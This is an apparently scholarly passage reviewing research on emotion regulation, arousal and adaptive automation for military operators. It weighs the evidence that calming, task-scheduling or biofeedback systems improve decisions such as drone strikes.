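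Reappraisal can also make people more cautious, as Morawetz, Mohr and colleagues (2019) found in two groups, of 22 and 29 people, in *The effect of emotion regulation on risk-taking and decision-related activity*. In each of 144 rounds, the volunteers looked at a picture for four seconds. When it was unpleasant, they either let themselves react or distanced themselves from it, for instance by telling themselves that it was only a picture. They then chose between a safe investment that returned 5 per cent and a risky one whose average return was between 5 and 11 per cent. They chose the safe investment more often after distancing themselves. Because the risky investment returned at least as much on average, reappraisal slightly harmed their decisions when judged by average winnings, the same standard that makes it look helpful in the balloon game.

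Volunteers in the first group felt worst after reacting freely to unpleasant pictures, best after neutral ones, and somewhere in between after distancing themselves. Yet they chose most cautiously after distancing, so their choices did not simply follow how bad they felt. Perhaps the effort of controlling an emotion makes people cautious, or the detached frame of mind lasts into the next task. In either case, a system that prompts an operator to reappraise may alter her decision through an effect that measuring her arousal would not detect.

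The evidence is more encouraging where the mistake is clear. People often choose differently when the same outcomes are described as gains or as losses, which psychologists call the framing effect. *Cognitive reappraisal reduces the susceptibility to the framing effect* (Miu and Crisan, 2011) found that reappraisal made people less vulnerable to it. Whatever her values, an operator should not decide differently when told that a man is 78 per cent likely to be a combatant than when told that there is a 22 per cent chance he is not. Reappraisal that removed this inconsistency would improve her judgement without anyone having to decide how much risk she ought to accept.

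Reappraisal may also leave useful emotion in place. In *Emotion Regulation and Behavior in an Individual Decision Trading Experiment*, researchers measured traders' heart rate and skin conductance and asked them in questionnaires how they handled emotion. Reappraisers were less aroused than other traders, and suppressors were more aroused. Among reappraisers, though, arousal caused by the trading itself was more strongly linked to choosing the option that paid more on average, especially after a loss. The traders were not randomly assigned a strategy, so they may have differed in other ways, but the result fits the idea that people can make a feeling less intense and still use it in a decision.

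### When a loss deserves extra weight

Reappraisal can change how much a possible loss counts. Sokol-Hessner and colleagues (2009), in *Thinking like a trader selectively reduces individuals' loss aversion*, asked volunteers to choose between gambles and guaranteed sums of money. The volunteers treated each choice as if it were the only one in one part of the experiment, and in another they took the view of a professional trader, for whom each choice is one of many in a portfolio. The researchers fitted an economic model to the choices to estimate how heavily each person weighted losses, and measured arousal by skin conductance. Dollar for dollar, losses aroused people more than gains did, and those with the largest difference were the most loss-averse. Thinking like a trader reduced both loss aversion and the extra arousal that losses caused.

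In 2013 Sokol-Hessner, Camerer and Phelps followed this up with brain imaging. The people whose loss aversion fell most also showed the largest drop in the response to losses in the amygdala, a region involved in detecting threats. Reeck and LaBar (2024), in *Reining in regret*, compared the same two instructions and found that the trader strategy also moderated regret. This makes it one of the better-supported ways to change how emotion enters a choice. It doesn't necessarily improve the choice, as a simple bet shows.

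Take an even chance to win 150 or lose 100. Let λ (lambda) be the number of times more heavily a person counts losses than gains. The bet's value to that person is then

½ × 150 − ½ × λ × 100 = 75 − 50λ.

Someone who counts losses twice as much as gains (λ = 2) scores the bet at −25 and refuses it. If a calming exercise lowers λ to 1.3, the score rises to +10 and the same person accepts, though the money and the odds are unchanged. The choice flips at λ = 1.5, the possible win divided by the possible loss.

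Calming improved this decision only if the loss deserved a weight below 1.5. There are two good reasons to think it often does. First, people misjudge how they will feel. *Stress effects on framed decisions* describes earlier research in which people expected a loss to hurt more than it did. Second, wins tend to offset losses over many small bets. A single bet has a 50 per cent chance of a loss, but a person who took it 100 times would gain 2,500 on average. They would lose money overall only if they won fewer than 40 times, which happens less than 2 per cent of the time. A trader who refused every such bet because they disliked losing would give up a nearly certain profit.

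Both reasons weaken when the stakes are large and the decision happens once. People generally show more loss aversion for these choices (Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge, 2018). Experience reduces loss aversion but doesn't remove it, and even professional traders and taxi drivers are loss-averse. Some of this may be a bias that persists despite practice. But somebody who could lose their home on a single bet is right to give the loss extra weight, because no later bets would make up for it.

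A bystander's death is even less like a small bet. It does not even out over a series of strikes, because ten correct strikes cannot make up for a dead child. How bad it is also doesn't depend on how the sensor operator will feel afterwards, so learning that she would recover sooner than she expects is no reason to give it less weight. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian when there is doubt. This rule gives more weight to the mistake of attacking a civilian than to the mistake of sparing a combatant. If the operator's alarm leads her to give that mistake similar extra weight, a system that calmed her until she thought like a trader would remove a caution that was deliberately written into the law.

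Stress does not always make people reckless about losses. People usually gamble to avoid a sure loss, but in *Stress effects on framed decisions* the stressed volunteers did so less than the others. The paper considers two explanations. Stress may have made the volunteers calculate more carefully, since negative emotion can encourage systematic thinking, or stress hormones may have pushed them towards habit. A system that calms people under stress might make their decisions worse if the first explanation is right and better if the second is. The volunteers' choices alone do not show which is right.

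### How much arousal is best

Engineers who want a target for arousal often start from the inverted U, a curve on which performance is poor when people are drowsy, best at some middle level of arousal, and poor again when they are frantic. The idea goes back to Robert Yerkes and John Dodson, who in 1908 used electric shocks to teach mice to choose a white box over a black one. Stronger shocks made the mice learn faster when the boxes were easy to tell apart, but moderate shocks worked better than strong ones when the boxes were hard to tell apart. Psychologists later replaced shock strength with arousal and learning speed with performance.

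More direct evidence comes from *Local cortical desynchronization and pupil-linked arousal differentially shape brain states* (Waschke, Tune and Obleser, 2019). In this study, 25 people judged whether a tone was high or low compared with the other tones in a set, while a camera tracked their pupil size as a sign of arousal. They told the tones apart best when their arousal was moderate. Their speed and their bias towards one answer depended instead on how irregular the activity was in the part of the brain that processes sound. That relationship was also an inverted U, but the irregularity was almost unrelated to pupil size. An operator could therefore be at the best level on one measure and far from it on the other.

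The best level also depends on the task. A simple model treats performance as falling with the square of the distance from the best level:

performance = maximum − k(a − a*)²,

where a is the operator's arousal, a* is the best level for the task, and k sets how quickly performance drops away. Lowering arousal by an amount d helps only if a − a* is greater than d/2, because otherwise the operator ends up further below the best level than she was above it. Suppose the sensor operator is at 7 on a ten-point scale and a breathing exercise would take her down to 5. If the best level for comparing a face with a photograph is 5, the exercise helps. If the best level for watching the edge of the picture for movement is 6.5, the exercise makes her worse. She may have to do both within the same four minutes.

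Operators make more errors when their arousal is either too low or too high, so a system could not determine from errors alone whether to rouse or calm them. If it assumed that mistakes meant stress, it could calm someone who was already half asleep. The helicopter pilot who seemed relaxed while he missed a low fuel level may have needed rousing, although a single case in a simulator cannot establish that.

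Some experiments don't show this curve. Waschke and colleagues cite several in which performance, or the brain's response to a signal, rose or fell steadily with arousal. Some of these may have covered only one side of an inverted U, but that explanation fits almost any result unless researchers say beforehand where the peak should be, so it doesn't help engineers much. Engineers would do better to measure each operator's performance on each important task at several levels of arousal and see how the two are related. Neurofeedback experiments have tried to move people towards the middle of the curve, which makes sense only for tasks where researchers have located the middle.

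This research leaves out decisions that depend partly on what the operator cares about, such as whether a strike is worth the risk to a bystander. Telling two tones apart and reading an altitude have correct answers, but no one can find the best level of arousal for judging a strike without first settling what a good judgement would be.

### The dispute over soldiers' emotions

Military writers disagree about this. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), argued that robots might one day behave better than human soldiers in battle. A robot need not fear for its survival, so it can hold its fire until it is sure of the target. It also has no anger or frustration to take out on civilians. Arkin pointed to the *Vincennes* as a case of people under stress seeing what they expected to see. He also cited a 2006 US Army survey in which soldiers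 in Iraq with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely as others to have mistreated non-combatants.

The survey does not prove that anger caused the mistreatment. Soldiers who had seen the most combat were also more likely to mistreat people, and combat could have caused both the anger and the mistreatment. Still, revenge killings are familiar enough that few people would deny Arkin's basic claim that anger and fear lead soldiers to do wrong.

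Wilson (2025), in *AI, war and (in)humanity*, accepts that emotions can lead to revenge and cruelty but rejects the conclusion that soldiers should feel less. Wilson treats emotion as part of moral judgement because it allows people to respond with empathy and caution when the rules do not settle a case. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage. Both call for reasonable judgement in unclear situations, where Wilson thinks emotion helps people notice what is at stake. Wilson also draws on the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who holds that combatants should always feel deep inhibitions about attacking non-combatants. On this view, killing ought to be hard for the person who does it, and a tool that made it easier would remove a check on violence.

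Part of Wilson's reply to people like Arkin, who propose replacing soldiers with machines, is that AI systems are opaque, so their behaviour is no more predictable than a soldier's. This has less force against a system that keeps the sensor operator calm but leaves her in charge. The argument about inhibition applies directly to that system, because the operator would still make the decision, but with less of the reluctance that Wilson wants to protect.

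*Role of emotions in responsible military AI* (van Diggelen, Metcalfe and colleagues, 2023) argues that everybody in the chain of decision-making needs an appropriate level of emotional involvement, a position that could accommodate both sides. It also suggests how designers might support that involvement. Wilson quotes the paper's view that human emotions "intrinsically reflect the human's personal values towards the decision-making problem". If so, a commander who feels nothing about a strike may be overlooking part of the problem. "Everybody" also includes the analyst who labels targets on a screen, far from any danger. That analyst may be too detached, so a system that aimed for the appropriate level would sometimes have to make people feel more.

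The two sides also have different emotions in mind. Arkin worries about fear for one's own life, anger and the wish for revenge, whereas Wilson defends empathy, caution and reluctance to kill. A person could consistently want less of the first group and more of the second. *Robotic Virtue, Military Ethics Education, and the Need for Proper Storytellers* (Syse and Cook, 2023) complicates this division a little by giving fear a constructive role in military ethics. Fear of doing something terrible may restrain a soldier, even if fear of being killed makes him shoot too soon.

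This distinction is useful in the sensor operator's case. She is in no physical danger at a ground station, so Arkin's argument about self-preservation hardly applies to her, though she could still be angry if someone had just attacked soldiers on her own side. Her fear of killing a child is the kind of inhibition that Wilson wants to keep. A system that could tell these emotions apart might satisfy both Arkin and Wilson, but one that measured and lowered arousal would weaken her reluctance to kill along with any desire for revenge.

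### Two benchmarks for a balanced state

Tretter's *Equipping AI-decision-support-systems with emotional capabilities* also argues that a decision-maker should be neither overwhelmed by emotion nor emotionless. He accepts that worry can make people think more thoroughly and empathy can make them more compassionate, so a system might warn people about too little emotion as well as too much. His two interim benchmarks, the typical level for the situation and the typical level for the person, are supposed to show how much emotion is appropriate.

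Suppose the child at the farmhouse is real, so alarm is the correct response. The sensor operator's arousal is 8 on a ten-point scale. Crews average 5 in the last minutes before a strike, and her own average across all her shifts is 3, with most readings within about a point of each average. By both benchmarks she is far too emotional, and the system would advise her to pause or hand over, even though nobody else on the crew, and none of its equipment, has responded correctly to what is in the picture.

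Both benchmarks fail here because they measure how unusual an emotion is, and she is reacting to something unusual. Most strikes in the data had no unmarked child in view, so the average shows how people feel when nothing like that is wrong.

Defining the situation more narrowly would not solve the problem. A score of 8 might be normal among operators who had noticed a possible child before a strike. But the system could choose that comparison only if its software had detected the possible child, which it had not. If it had, the system should have warned the crew about the child rather than trying to change the operator's pulse.

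The benchmarks can also classify worrying states as normal. If most crews under attack are as frightened as the crew of the *Vincennes*, that level of fear is typical for the situation and triggers no warning. An operator who has become numb after hundreds of strikes is at her own typical level every night, so she counts as balanced by the personal benchmark. Van Diggelen and colleagues would presumably want someone to notice that she no longer feels much about what she does.

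Instead of typical levels of emotion, engineers could use the levels that accompanied good decisions in the past. This would be an improvement, but rare cases would still cause trouble. Imagine a review of 1,000 planned strikes, 10 of which had a bystander whom the software had missed. Operators showed strong alarm in 8 of those 10 cases and in 40 of the other 990. Only 8 of the 48 alarmed operators were responding to a real bystander, so a system trained on these records could easily associate alarm with mistakes. But the chance of a missed bystander was almost 17 per cent when the operator was alarmed, compared with 1 per cent across all the strikes. Alarm would therefore be one of the best warnings the crew had, even though it would usually be wrong. The system could make use of that warning by asking the operator what she had seen. If it calmed her down instead, the crew could lose 8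 of the 10 chances to save someone.

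## Does it help when the machine changes the task or takes it over?

Asking an operator what she has seen takes time and attention that she may not have. A system can instead change her work by slowing it down, holding some of it back or doing part of it for her. In several small experiments, operators did better at their main tasks when they got help while overloaded, but they sometimes did worse at other tasks or missed things they needed to know. These systems responded mainly to workload. One also used measures of stress and arousal, but none timed its help by fear, anger or distress.

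### Help at the right moment

Russell (2005), in *Operator State Estimation for Adaptive Aiding in Uninhabited Combat Air Vehicles*, tested adaptive aiding for the US Air Force. In a simulator, operators controlled several armed drones on a mission against enemy air defences. They had to find targets in radar images in time for the drones to release their weapons, and also deal with faults in the aircraft. A classifier estimated their workload from brain waves and other body signals, and the simulator adjusted the task when the estimate was high. Missed weapons releases, which counted as mission failures, fell by 67 per cent.

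Russell developed the classifier with six operators who did each task separately. A small neural network outperformed the other methods in most comparisons, but its accuracy ranged from 59 to 91 per cent, depending on which kind of mental demand it had to recognise.

Russell also gave some operators help at random moments, and they did no better than operators who had no help. Any aid that makes a task easier is likely to improve performance, whether or not the sensors work. But if random help and help timed by the sensors make the task equally easy, and only the timed help improves performance, the timing must be responsible. The advantage of good timing may be smaller than Russell's result suggests, because random aid did bring some benefit in a follow-up that he and Glenn Wilson published in 2007.

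Even if the system clearly outperformed random aid, that would not prove it needs body sensors. The hard moments in a simulated mission are hard for almost everybody, so a simple rule, such as helping whenever a new radar image arrives, might identify most of them. *The role of operator state assessment in adaptive automation* (Veltman and Jansen, 2006) compares the possible triggers for aid. A system that responds to mistakes acts too late, and an operator who mostly watches automation makes few visible mistakes. A system that responds to task difficulty can act earlier, but it also takes work away from people who are coping, which leaves them less aware of what is going on. In principle, measuring the operator's state avoids both problems.

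Operators could also ask for help themselves. Veltman and Jansen describe an earlier experiment in which people managed a task better when they could switch the automation on themselves than when it was always on or always off. They warn that people tend to underestimate their own abilities and might hand work over too soon. Still, a button is cheap and requires no wearable sensors. A system that reads operators' bodies should therefore have to outperform a button, as well as aid given at random.

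### Holding back messages

Honeywell designed its Communications Scheduler, under the same DARPA programme as Boeing's prototype, to help soldiers who receive more radio traffic than they can follow. In interviews about past operations, the designers had heard of a raid in which a commander missed radio messages about a change of plan and didn't know about it until another commander grabbed him and told him.

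*Closing the Loop of an Adaptive System with Cognitive State* (Dorneich, Whitlow and colleagues, 2004) reports a test of an early version with 12 men, each of whom led a platoon through a hostile town in a video game. Before each message, the software checked estimates of the man's engagement, arousal and stress, based on his brain waves, heartbeat, pupil size, sweat and tension in a shoulder muscle. It could then play the message normally, play it after a more noticeable tone, show it as text or hold it until the mission was over. Afterwards it used brain signals to estimate whether he had taken the message in, and repeated it if he seemed to have missed it.

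This experiment came the closest of all of these to measuring emotion. But its stress gauge was meant to detect the strain of doing several tasks at once, and the test didn't distinguish that strain from fear or frustration.

When the workload was high, the men understood the messages better with the scheduler on and hit more enemy soldiers. They also took longer to reach their objective, partly because they sometimes stopped to listen when they heard a warning tone. They were not shot significantly more often in the game, but standing still could be more dangerous in a real street.

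The repeated messages show that imperfect sensing can still be useful. The men acknowledged 72.5 per cent of messages the first time. The software repeated 71.6 per cent of those they had missed and 23.7 per cent of those they had acknowledged. For every 100 messages that needed a reply, it therefore made about 20 useful repeats and 17 that may have been unnecessary, though some of the men may have said "acknowledge" without listening. The men answered 95 per cent of the repeats that followed a missed message, which would raise the total from about 73 replies to 91. A needless repeat takes only a few seconds of attention, so many of them are acceptable.

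The later version held messages back more aggressively. Dorneich, Ververs and colleagues (2006), in *Neuro-Physiologically-Driven Adaptive Automation to Improve Decision Making Under Stress*, tested it outdoors with eight men who walked a marked route while playing the role of platoon leader. The men kept running totals of the civilians, enemies and friendly troops reported by radio, tracked three squads so that they could order the right one to move, and solved arithmetic problems that interrupted them twice a minute. This version measured workload from brain waves alone. When it detected high workload, it sent low-priority messages to a handheld computer as text and let urgent ones through by radio.

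During the busy periods, accuracy rose from 67 to 96 per cent on the running totals and from 68 to 96 per cent on tracking the squads. The men also found the work less demanding and less frustrating. But correct answers to questions about the low-priority messages fell from 30 per cent to zero, because the men had not had time to open them. They could have caught up in the next quiet period, so the loss was temporary, and they had missed most of this information even without the scheduler.

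These are large gains, but they don't show that the brain sensors were necessary. The delayed messages were radio counts, so the men had less to listen to while they were counting. Once the scheduler started, it stayed on until the man pressed a button to confirm that he had read everything. In a busy period of about five minutes, a switch triggered by the number of incoming messages might have worked just as well. The researchers did not compare the scheduler with such a switch or with delays at random times.

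The scheduler also depended on someone labelling each message correctly. Suppose a patrol near the farmhouse sends a routine report that a family has moved in next door. If the software classes routine reports as low priority, it will hold this one back when the sensor operator's workload is highest, and she will have no reason to look for it. She could do better on the tasks the system tracks and still make a worse decision about the strike.

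The cockpit guide that Wen and colleagues built also leaves out details when a pilot is overloaded. But preflight checks follow a known sequence, so the designers could work out in advance which details a pilot can do without. Nobody can do that for a strike in which the software has missed the important detail.

### More help or better timing?

In *Real-time adaptive automation system based on identification of operator functional state (OFS)*, Ting, Nassef and colleagues at the University of Sheffield used a simulated space cabin in which the operator had to keep oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within safe limits. The system estimated mental load from heart-rate variability and a ratio of brain waves that usually rises with concentration. It used these signals to predict when the operator's control was likely to worsen, then automated one more part of the job.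 This system, too, measured workload and effort rather than emotion.

Nine people used the predictive system for 40 minutes, then a version that added automation only after an error, and then the predictive system again. The average error score was 0.048 in the first run, 0.073 with the error-triggered version and 0.064 in the last run. Prediction seemed to help, but much less the second time. In Ting and colleagues' figures, three of the nine operators had higher error scores in the first predictive run than with the error-triggered version, although they write that every operator showed some advantage.

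The predictive version also provided much more automation, with an average level of 1.8 in the first run, compared with 0.5 for the error-triggered version. More automation would be expected to reduce errors by itself, so without a group that received the same amount at random, nobody can tell how much the sensors contributed. Russell's comparison was designed to avoid this problem.

The amount of help also varied greatly between people, with average levels from 1.0 to 2.9 in the first predictive run. Ting and colleagues used the same rules for everyone but weighted them separately for each person, and concluded that this might not be enough to account for individual differences. The brain-wave ratio was also ambiguous because it rises with effort but falls with fatigue. A low reading can mean that someone finds the work easy, is exhausted or has stopped trying.

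A driving study seems at first to show that adaptive automation can do harm. Taylor (2012), in *Comparing Types Of Adaptive Automation Within A Multi-tasking Environment*, analysed data from 60 students who controlled a simulated unmanned ground vehicle. They steered it along a route, watched its video for armed enemies and reported changes to symbols on a map. For 29 of them, automation could take over the steering, either throughout or by switching on and off as the map task became harder and easier.

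These students correctly identified 43.3 per cent of the changes on the map when the automation was constant, and 40.8 per cent when it was adaptive. Their heart-rate variability was also lower with adaptive automation, which suggests a higher workload. They did not report more stress, however, and across the whole experiment students were slightly better at spotting threats when the automation was adaptive. Taylor nevertheless calls adaptive driving automation "clearly detrimental".

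That conclusion goes too far, because the students had to steer whenever the automation was off. Steering half the time is more work than never steering, no matter what triggers the switches. The switches also followed a script. Taylor measured the students' workload and stress to see the effects, but did not use those measurements to decide when to switch.

The timing was also poor. Taylor delayed each switch by three minutes to imitate the time a real system might need to detect a change in the operator. But the difficulty changed every six minutes, so the automation was on for exactly half of the hard minutes and half of the easy ones, which is no better than random switching would do on average. The study therefore shows what may happen when help arrives late, but it provides little evidence about a system that detects overload within seconds.

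### When the operator and the machine both adapt

Helping quickly creates a different problem, because operators are already adjusting to the work themselves. Veltman and Jansen, who worked at the Dutch research organisation TNO, point out that when a task gets harder, operators put in more effort or lower their standards, for example by working more slowly or skipping something minor. If a machine changes the task at the same time, the operator and the machine are each reacting to a situation that the other is changing.

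Veltman and Jansen make this argument in words, but a simple model shows how it could happen. Let the error be the gap between the operator's workload and the level that suits her. A positive error means she has too much to do and a negative one means she has too little. At each step she corrects a fraction *c* of the error and the machine corrects a fraction *k*, so

next error = (1 − *c* − *k*) × current error.

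Suppose *c* is 0.9 and *k* is 1.2, so that the machine overcorrects a little. The error starts at 10.

| Step | Operator alone | Machine alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | −2 | −11 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 12.1 |
| 3 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −13.3 |

Either of them alone would solve the problem, but together they make the workload swing between too much and too little. Each swing is bigger than the last because the error shrinks only if *c* + *k* is between 0 and 2, and here the sum is 2.1.

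Engineers could set the machine to correct less of the error. With *k* at 0.1, the error disappears in one step if the operator still corrects 0.9 of it. But if a tired operator corrects only 0.2, an error of 7 remains after one step and 4.9 after two. A setting that is safe with an alert operator may therefore do too little for an exhausted one, who needs more help.

The results from Russell and Honeywell suggest that Veltman and Jansen were too pessimistic about such a system. They thought it was unlikely to work properly, but noted that it had not yet been tested. Some designers took steps to prevent rapid swings. Honeywell's scheduler did not switch off every time the workload dipped, and the Sheffield system changed the automation one level at a time and waited 150 seconds after an error before switching again. These precautions make a system steadier, but if the wait is too long, the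 help arrives when the operator no longer needs it, as in Taylor's experiment.

The Dutch researchers also doubted that body signals could follow an operator's state closely enough. They analysed data from nine Dutch navy officers who handled simulated air and sea attacks while sensors recorded their heartbeat, breathing and blinks. The signals did not rise and fall with the number of events the officers had to deal with. In one group, the third scenario appeared to take the most effort judging by heart rate, but less effort judging by heart-rate variability. Talking may have caused part of the conflict, since it changes breathing, which affects heart-rate variability. The test was not severe, because the difficulty varied only moderately.

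Asking the officers was also unreliable. A wrist device prompted them to rate their time pressure every 90 seconds, but ratings were missing in 11 of 30 sessions, often when the officer was busiest. The missing ratings may be a sign of overload, but a system that relied on asking the sensor operator about her alarm could get no reply when the answer mattered most.

Veltman and Jansen recommend leaving the main task alone as long as the operator is adapting to it. The system could still delay unimportant information or send new tasks to a colleague. They also accept that brain-wave systems can work by giving more work to an operator whose attention is drifting, because such an operator has stopped adapting.

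### What a simulated crew can show

*Emotion-Aware Cognitive Load Management in Human-AI Teaming for Defense Operations* (Margondai, Von Ahlefeldt and colleagues, 2025) compared two AI systems using 100 simulated operators. The "emotion-aware" system reduced an operator's workload when it detected stress, while the other never adjusted the work.

At each of 30,000 steps, a simulated operator was calm, stressed or overloaded. The chance of moving between states depended on factors such as experience, resilience, workload and the AI's help. With the emotion-aware AI, the operators were calm 40.6 per cent of the time, compared with 33.1 per cent without it, and overloaded 26.2 per cent of the time, compared with 33.3 per cent. They also reacted about 8 milliseconds faster.

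These figures follow from assumptions the researchers put into the model. They assumed that workload helps to cause stress and that the AI could reduce workload, so it is unsurprising that the AI reduced stress. They also assumed that stress adds 30 milliseconds to a person's reaction time and overload adds 60. The difference between the two AIs was highly statistically significant, but this only means it was unlikely to come from random variation among the simulated operators. It is not evidence that real people would respond the same way.

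The emotional data were also limited. The heart and sweat signals came from car drivers, the brain signals were artificial, and nobody had checked how accurately the classifier identified the three states. These states describe stress and overload, so the model could not distinguish fear from anger, or alarm about a child from distress about a phone call. Its performance measures were reaction time, visual accuracy and reasoning, none of which would show whether the work the AI removed had been important.

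Engineers could still use a simulation of this kind before a trial with people. It could show how often the classifier can be wrong before the help does more harm than good, or whether the system starts to swing like the one in the table. But it cannot show whether real operators would trust the AI, resent it or work differently because they knew it was there. It also cannot show whether a calmer operator would make a better decision about a strike.

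### Taking control from an emotional operator

Some proposals go further than reducing the workload. Tretter's system would only recommend a handover, but the software Qi and colleagues imagine could smooth an emotional operator's movements or take control away.

Machines already take control in some emergencies. Dorneich and colleagues mention an aircraft system that pulls the plane up when it is about to hit the ground and the pilot has not reacted. The system doesn't need to detect whether the pilot is frightened, distracted or unconscious. The danger is measurable, there is no time to ask the pilot, and climbing is almost certainly right. None of these conditions holds when an upset operator is deciding whether a man is a combatant.

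Veltman and Jansen suggest a stricter test than strong emotion. They would consider a takeover when the operator no longer adapts, for instance when the task becomes very demanding and she doesn't increase her effort, or when she puts great effort into something easy. This test requires data on how hard the task is and how much it matters, as well as on how her body is reacting. It could still go wrong for the sensor operator, because if the software has missed the child, the system would rate the task as easy and her effort as excessive.

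A takeover also has drawbacks, even when the operator really is impaired. Veltman and Jansen cite research showing that people need time to adjust when they switch between watching a system and controlling it, even if they choose when to switch. A colleague who takes the sensor operator's seat two minutes before a strike has to learn what the operator already knows, and it may be unclear afterwards which of them was responsible.

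Suppose an impaired operator makes a serious mistake in 30 per cent of such decisions, an unimpaired one in 5 per cent, and a colleague who has just taken over in 10 per cent. If only one alarm in ten is correct, as in the earlier example of false alarms, leaving the operator in charge leads to a mistake in

0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 5 = 7.5 per cent

of the cases that trigger an alarm. Replacing her every time would raise this to 10 per cent. With these invented figures, a takeover reduces mistakes only if more than one alarm in five is correct.

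Slowing the operator down is easier to defend if the delay applies only to irreversible actions. If the system required a second confirmation before the missile launch, the crew would have time to look again at the small figure. But delaying every command could be disastrous. Once the missile is in the air, the child's only chance may be for the sensor operator to move the laser away from the farmhouse within seconds. Her hand will probably move suddenly, and software that smooths an agitated operator's movements could slow it down.

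## Does it help when the machine shows operators their own arousal?

A system can show an agitated operator how agitated she is and let her calm herself, instead of smoothing her movements for her. Engineers call this biofeedback when the live signal comes from the body and neurofeedback when it comes from the brain. Most people can learn to change the signal, and in some experiments participants also flew or shot better. There is much less evidence that they made better decisions, partly because few researchers have measured decisions.

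### A heartbeat that follows the brain

In 2019 Josef Faller and colleagues at Columbia University tested neurofeedback on a hard flying task in virtual reality. Volunteers steered an aircraft through a series of narrow boundaries, and a flight ended when they missed one or crashed into it. Tasks like this quickly make people tense, and tense people tend to overcorrect, which makes another failure more likely. Scalp electrodes recorded the volunteers' brain waves, and software used them to estimate arousal. The volunteers heard a heartbeat sound that grew louder as the estimate rose, and they tried to keep it quiet.

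On other flights, the volunteers heard either sham feedback, which did not follow their own arousal, or nothing. They flew significantly longer and farther before failing when they heard the true signal. The sham flights were a check on whether any sound could help, either by giving people something to concentrate on or because they expect it to help. The volunteers' pupils and heart-rate variability also indicated that their arousal had fallen. These measurements were separate from the brain signal, so the volunteers had probably not just found a trick for quieting the sound.

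The task was designed to push people past the peak of the inverted U, so calming them was likely to help. The same feedback could make a bored operator perform worse. The volunteers did better with the sound than in silence, which suggests that it helped while it was playing. If they had fully learned to calm themselves, they should have flown just as well without it.

*Through the eye to the brain* describes a similar effect on a much simpler task. People responded faster and more consistently to an unusual tone when they used live feedback to shrink their pupils, a sign of lower arousal, than when they enlarged them or did a control task. This evidence is indirect because the participants were not operators and only had to press a button.

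### When the signal competes with the task

Hearing feedback on their own arousal gives operators one more thing to attend to. In *Design and Experimental Investigation of a Multi-Level Heartbeat Sound Feedback-Based Neurofeedback System*, Hu, Kang and colleagues (2026) looked for effects of this added demand in 22 shooters who had each had about 30 hours of instruction. In a single session, the shooters fired in silence and with two kinds of feedback. Both used a heartbeat sound that changed in speed and loudness with the shooter's brain waves. One rewarded a drop in theta waves, which tend to be weaker in expert shooters just before a shot. The other rewarded a rise in the sensorimotor rhythm, which tends to be stronger in experts.

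The theta feedback changed the shooters' brain activity as intended, but the other kind produced no clear change across the group. Neither improved scores, and the shooters took longer to aim. Hu and colleagues suggest that following the sound was a second task that competed with shooting. That is plausible, but without a sham condition the experiment cannot separate the effort of using the feedback from the distraction of hearing any changing sound while aiming.

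Another possible explanation comes from the shooters who managed to lower their theta waves, because their sensorimotor rhythm fell too. They moved closer to the expert pattern in theta but further from it in sensorimotor rhythm, so the feedback may have lowered theta as intended without putting them in a better state for shooting.

The Columbia volunteers also had to listen to a heartbeat while they worked, and it helped them. Perhaps they had more to gain, because the flying task raised their arousal sharply, whereas a shooter on a quiet range may already be calm enough. The sensor operator also has to listen to the intercom, and in the four minutes before a strike, a heartbeat in her headset could cover a colleague's remark about the farmhouse.

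Operators can avoid this competition by training beforehand, but engineers still have to choose the right signal. Gong, Nan and colleagues (2020), in *Efficacy, Trainability, and Neuroplasticity of SMR vs. Alpha Rhythm Shooting Performance Neurofeedback*, randomly divided 45 people into three groups. One trained the sensorimotor rhythm, and another trained alpha waves, which people often associate with relaxation. Jacques, Quiquempoix and colleagues (2024) report in *Interest of neurofeedback training for cognitive performance and risk of brain disorders* that the sensorimotor group shot better after six 25-minute sessions over three weeks, while the alpha group shot worse. Accurate feedback can therefore train people to enter a state that harms their work.

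Some people never learn to control the signal. Hu and colleagues cite estimates of 15 to 30 per cent for systems of this kind, and Jacques and colleagues note that some people fail even after many sessions. An air force that relied on this training would need an alternative for crew members who could not learn it. Jacques and colleagues also found only a few studies of neurofeedback for soldiers' performance.

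### Training pilots before they fly

*Psychophysiological and Dual-Task Effects of Biofeedback and Neurofeedback Interventions in Airforce Pilots* (Fuentes-García, Leon-Llamas and Villafaina, 2025) reports a study of all 12 trainees in the final stage of the Spanish Air Force's fighter pilot course. Six trainees, chosen at random, received 24 sessions of feedback over 16 weeks, while the other six flew the same missions without it. The feedback group learned to control their breathing, sweat, skin temperature, heart-rate variability and brain waves. In one exercise, a boat on the screen moved ahead when the trainee's sensorimotor rhythm rose. Each session took place 90 to 120 minutes before the briefing for a flight in an F-5 jet, a simulator or virtual reality.

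After the course, the trained pilots had higher heart-rate variability at rest, during recorded cockpit alarms, while doing sums and in real flights. They also got more sums right, reacted faster when tapping lights while listing words, and reported less anxiety and more confidence.

The effects in real flights are encouraging because the pilots achieved them without the training screen. But the tests came at the end of the course, so they do not show whether the skill lasted. With six people in each group, one unusual trainee could change an average considerably. There was also no sham training, so the attention the six trained pilots received, or their belief in the method, could have reduced their anxiety and raised their confidence.

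The trial's reported results also don't include a score for how well anyone flew. Mental arithmetic helps a fighter pilot work out headings and fuel, but a pilot who is quick at it can still choose a bad moment to attack, and greater confidence is an improvement only if the pilot's flying justifies it.

NASA engineers have built the feedback into the simulator itself. Stephens and colleagues describe Stress Counter-response Training, which Palsson and Pope introduced in 1999. The simulator's instruments work properly only while the trainee's body stays calm, so a trainee who panics in a simulated emergency loses some of the equipment needed to handle it. The trainee must calm down while still flying to get it back. A drone simulator could do the same by blurring the sensor operator's camera image as her pulse rises.

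Making instruments fail when an operator is stressed makes sense only in training, because in a real emergency the failures would cause more stress. Even in a simulator, the method teaches operators that arousal always makes things worse, which is a drawback for those whose alarm may be justified.

Another NASA experiment taught people to notice their level of engagement before they tried to change it. Prinzel, Pope and Freeman (2002) divided a brain-wave index of engagement into six ranges, asked participants to guess which range they were in, and told them whether they were right. Participants reached 70 per cent accuracy, compared with about 17 per cent for random guessing. They then worked with automation that switched on and off according to their engagement. They kept their engagement steadier than other participants did, so the automation switched less often, and they performed better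 and reported a lower workload.

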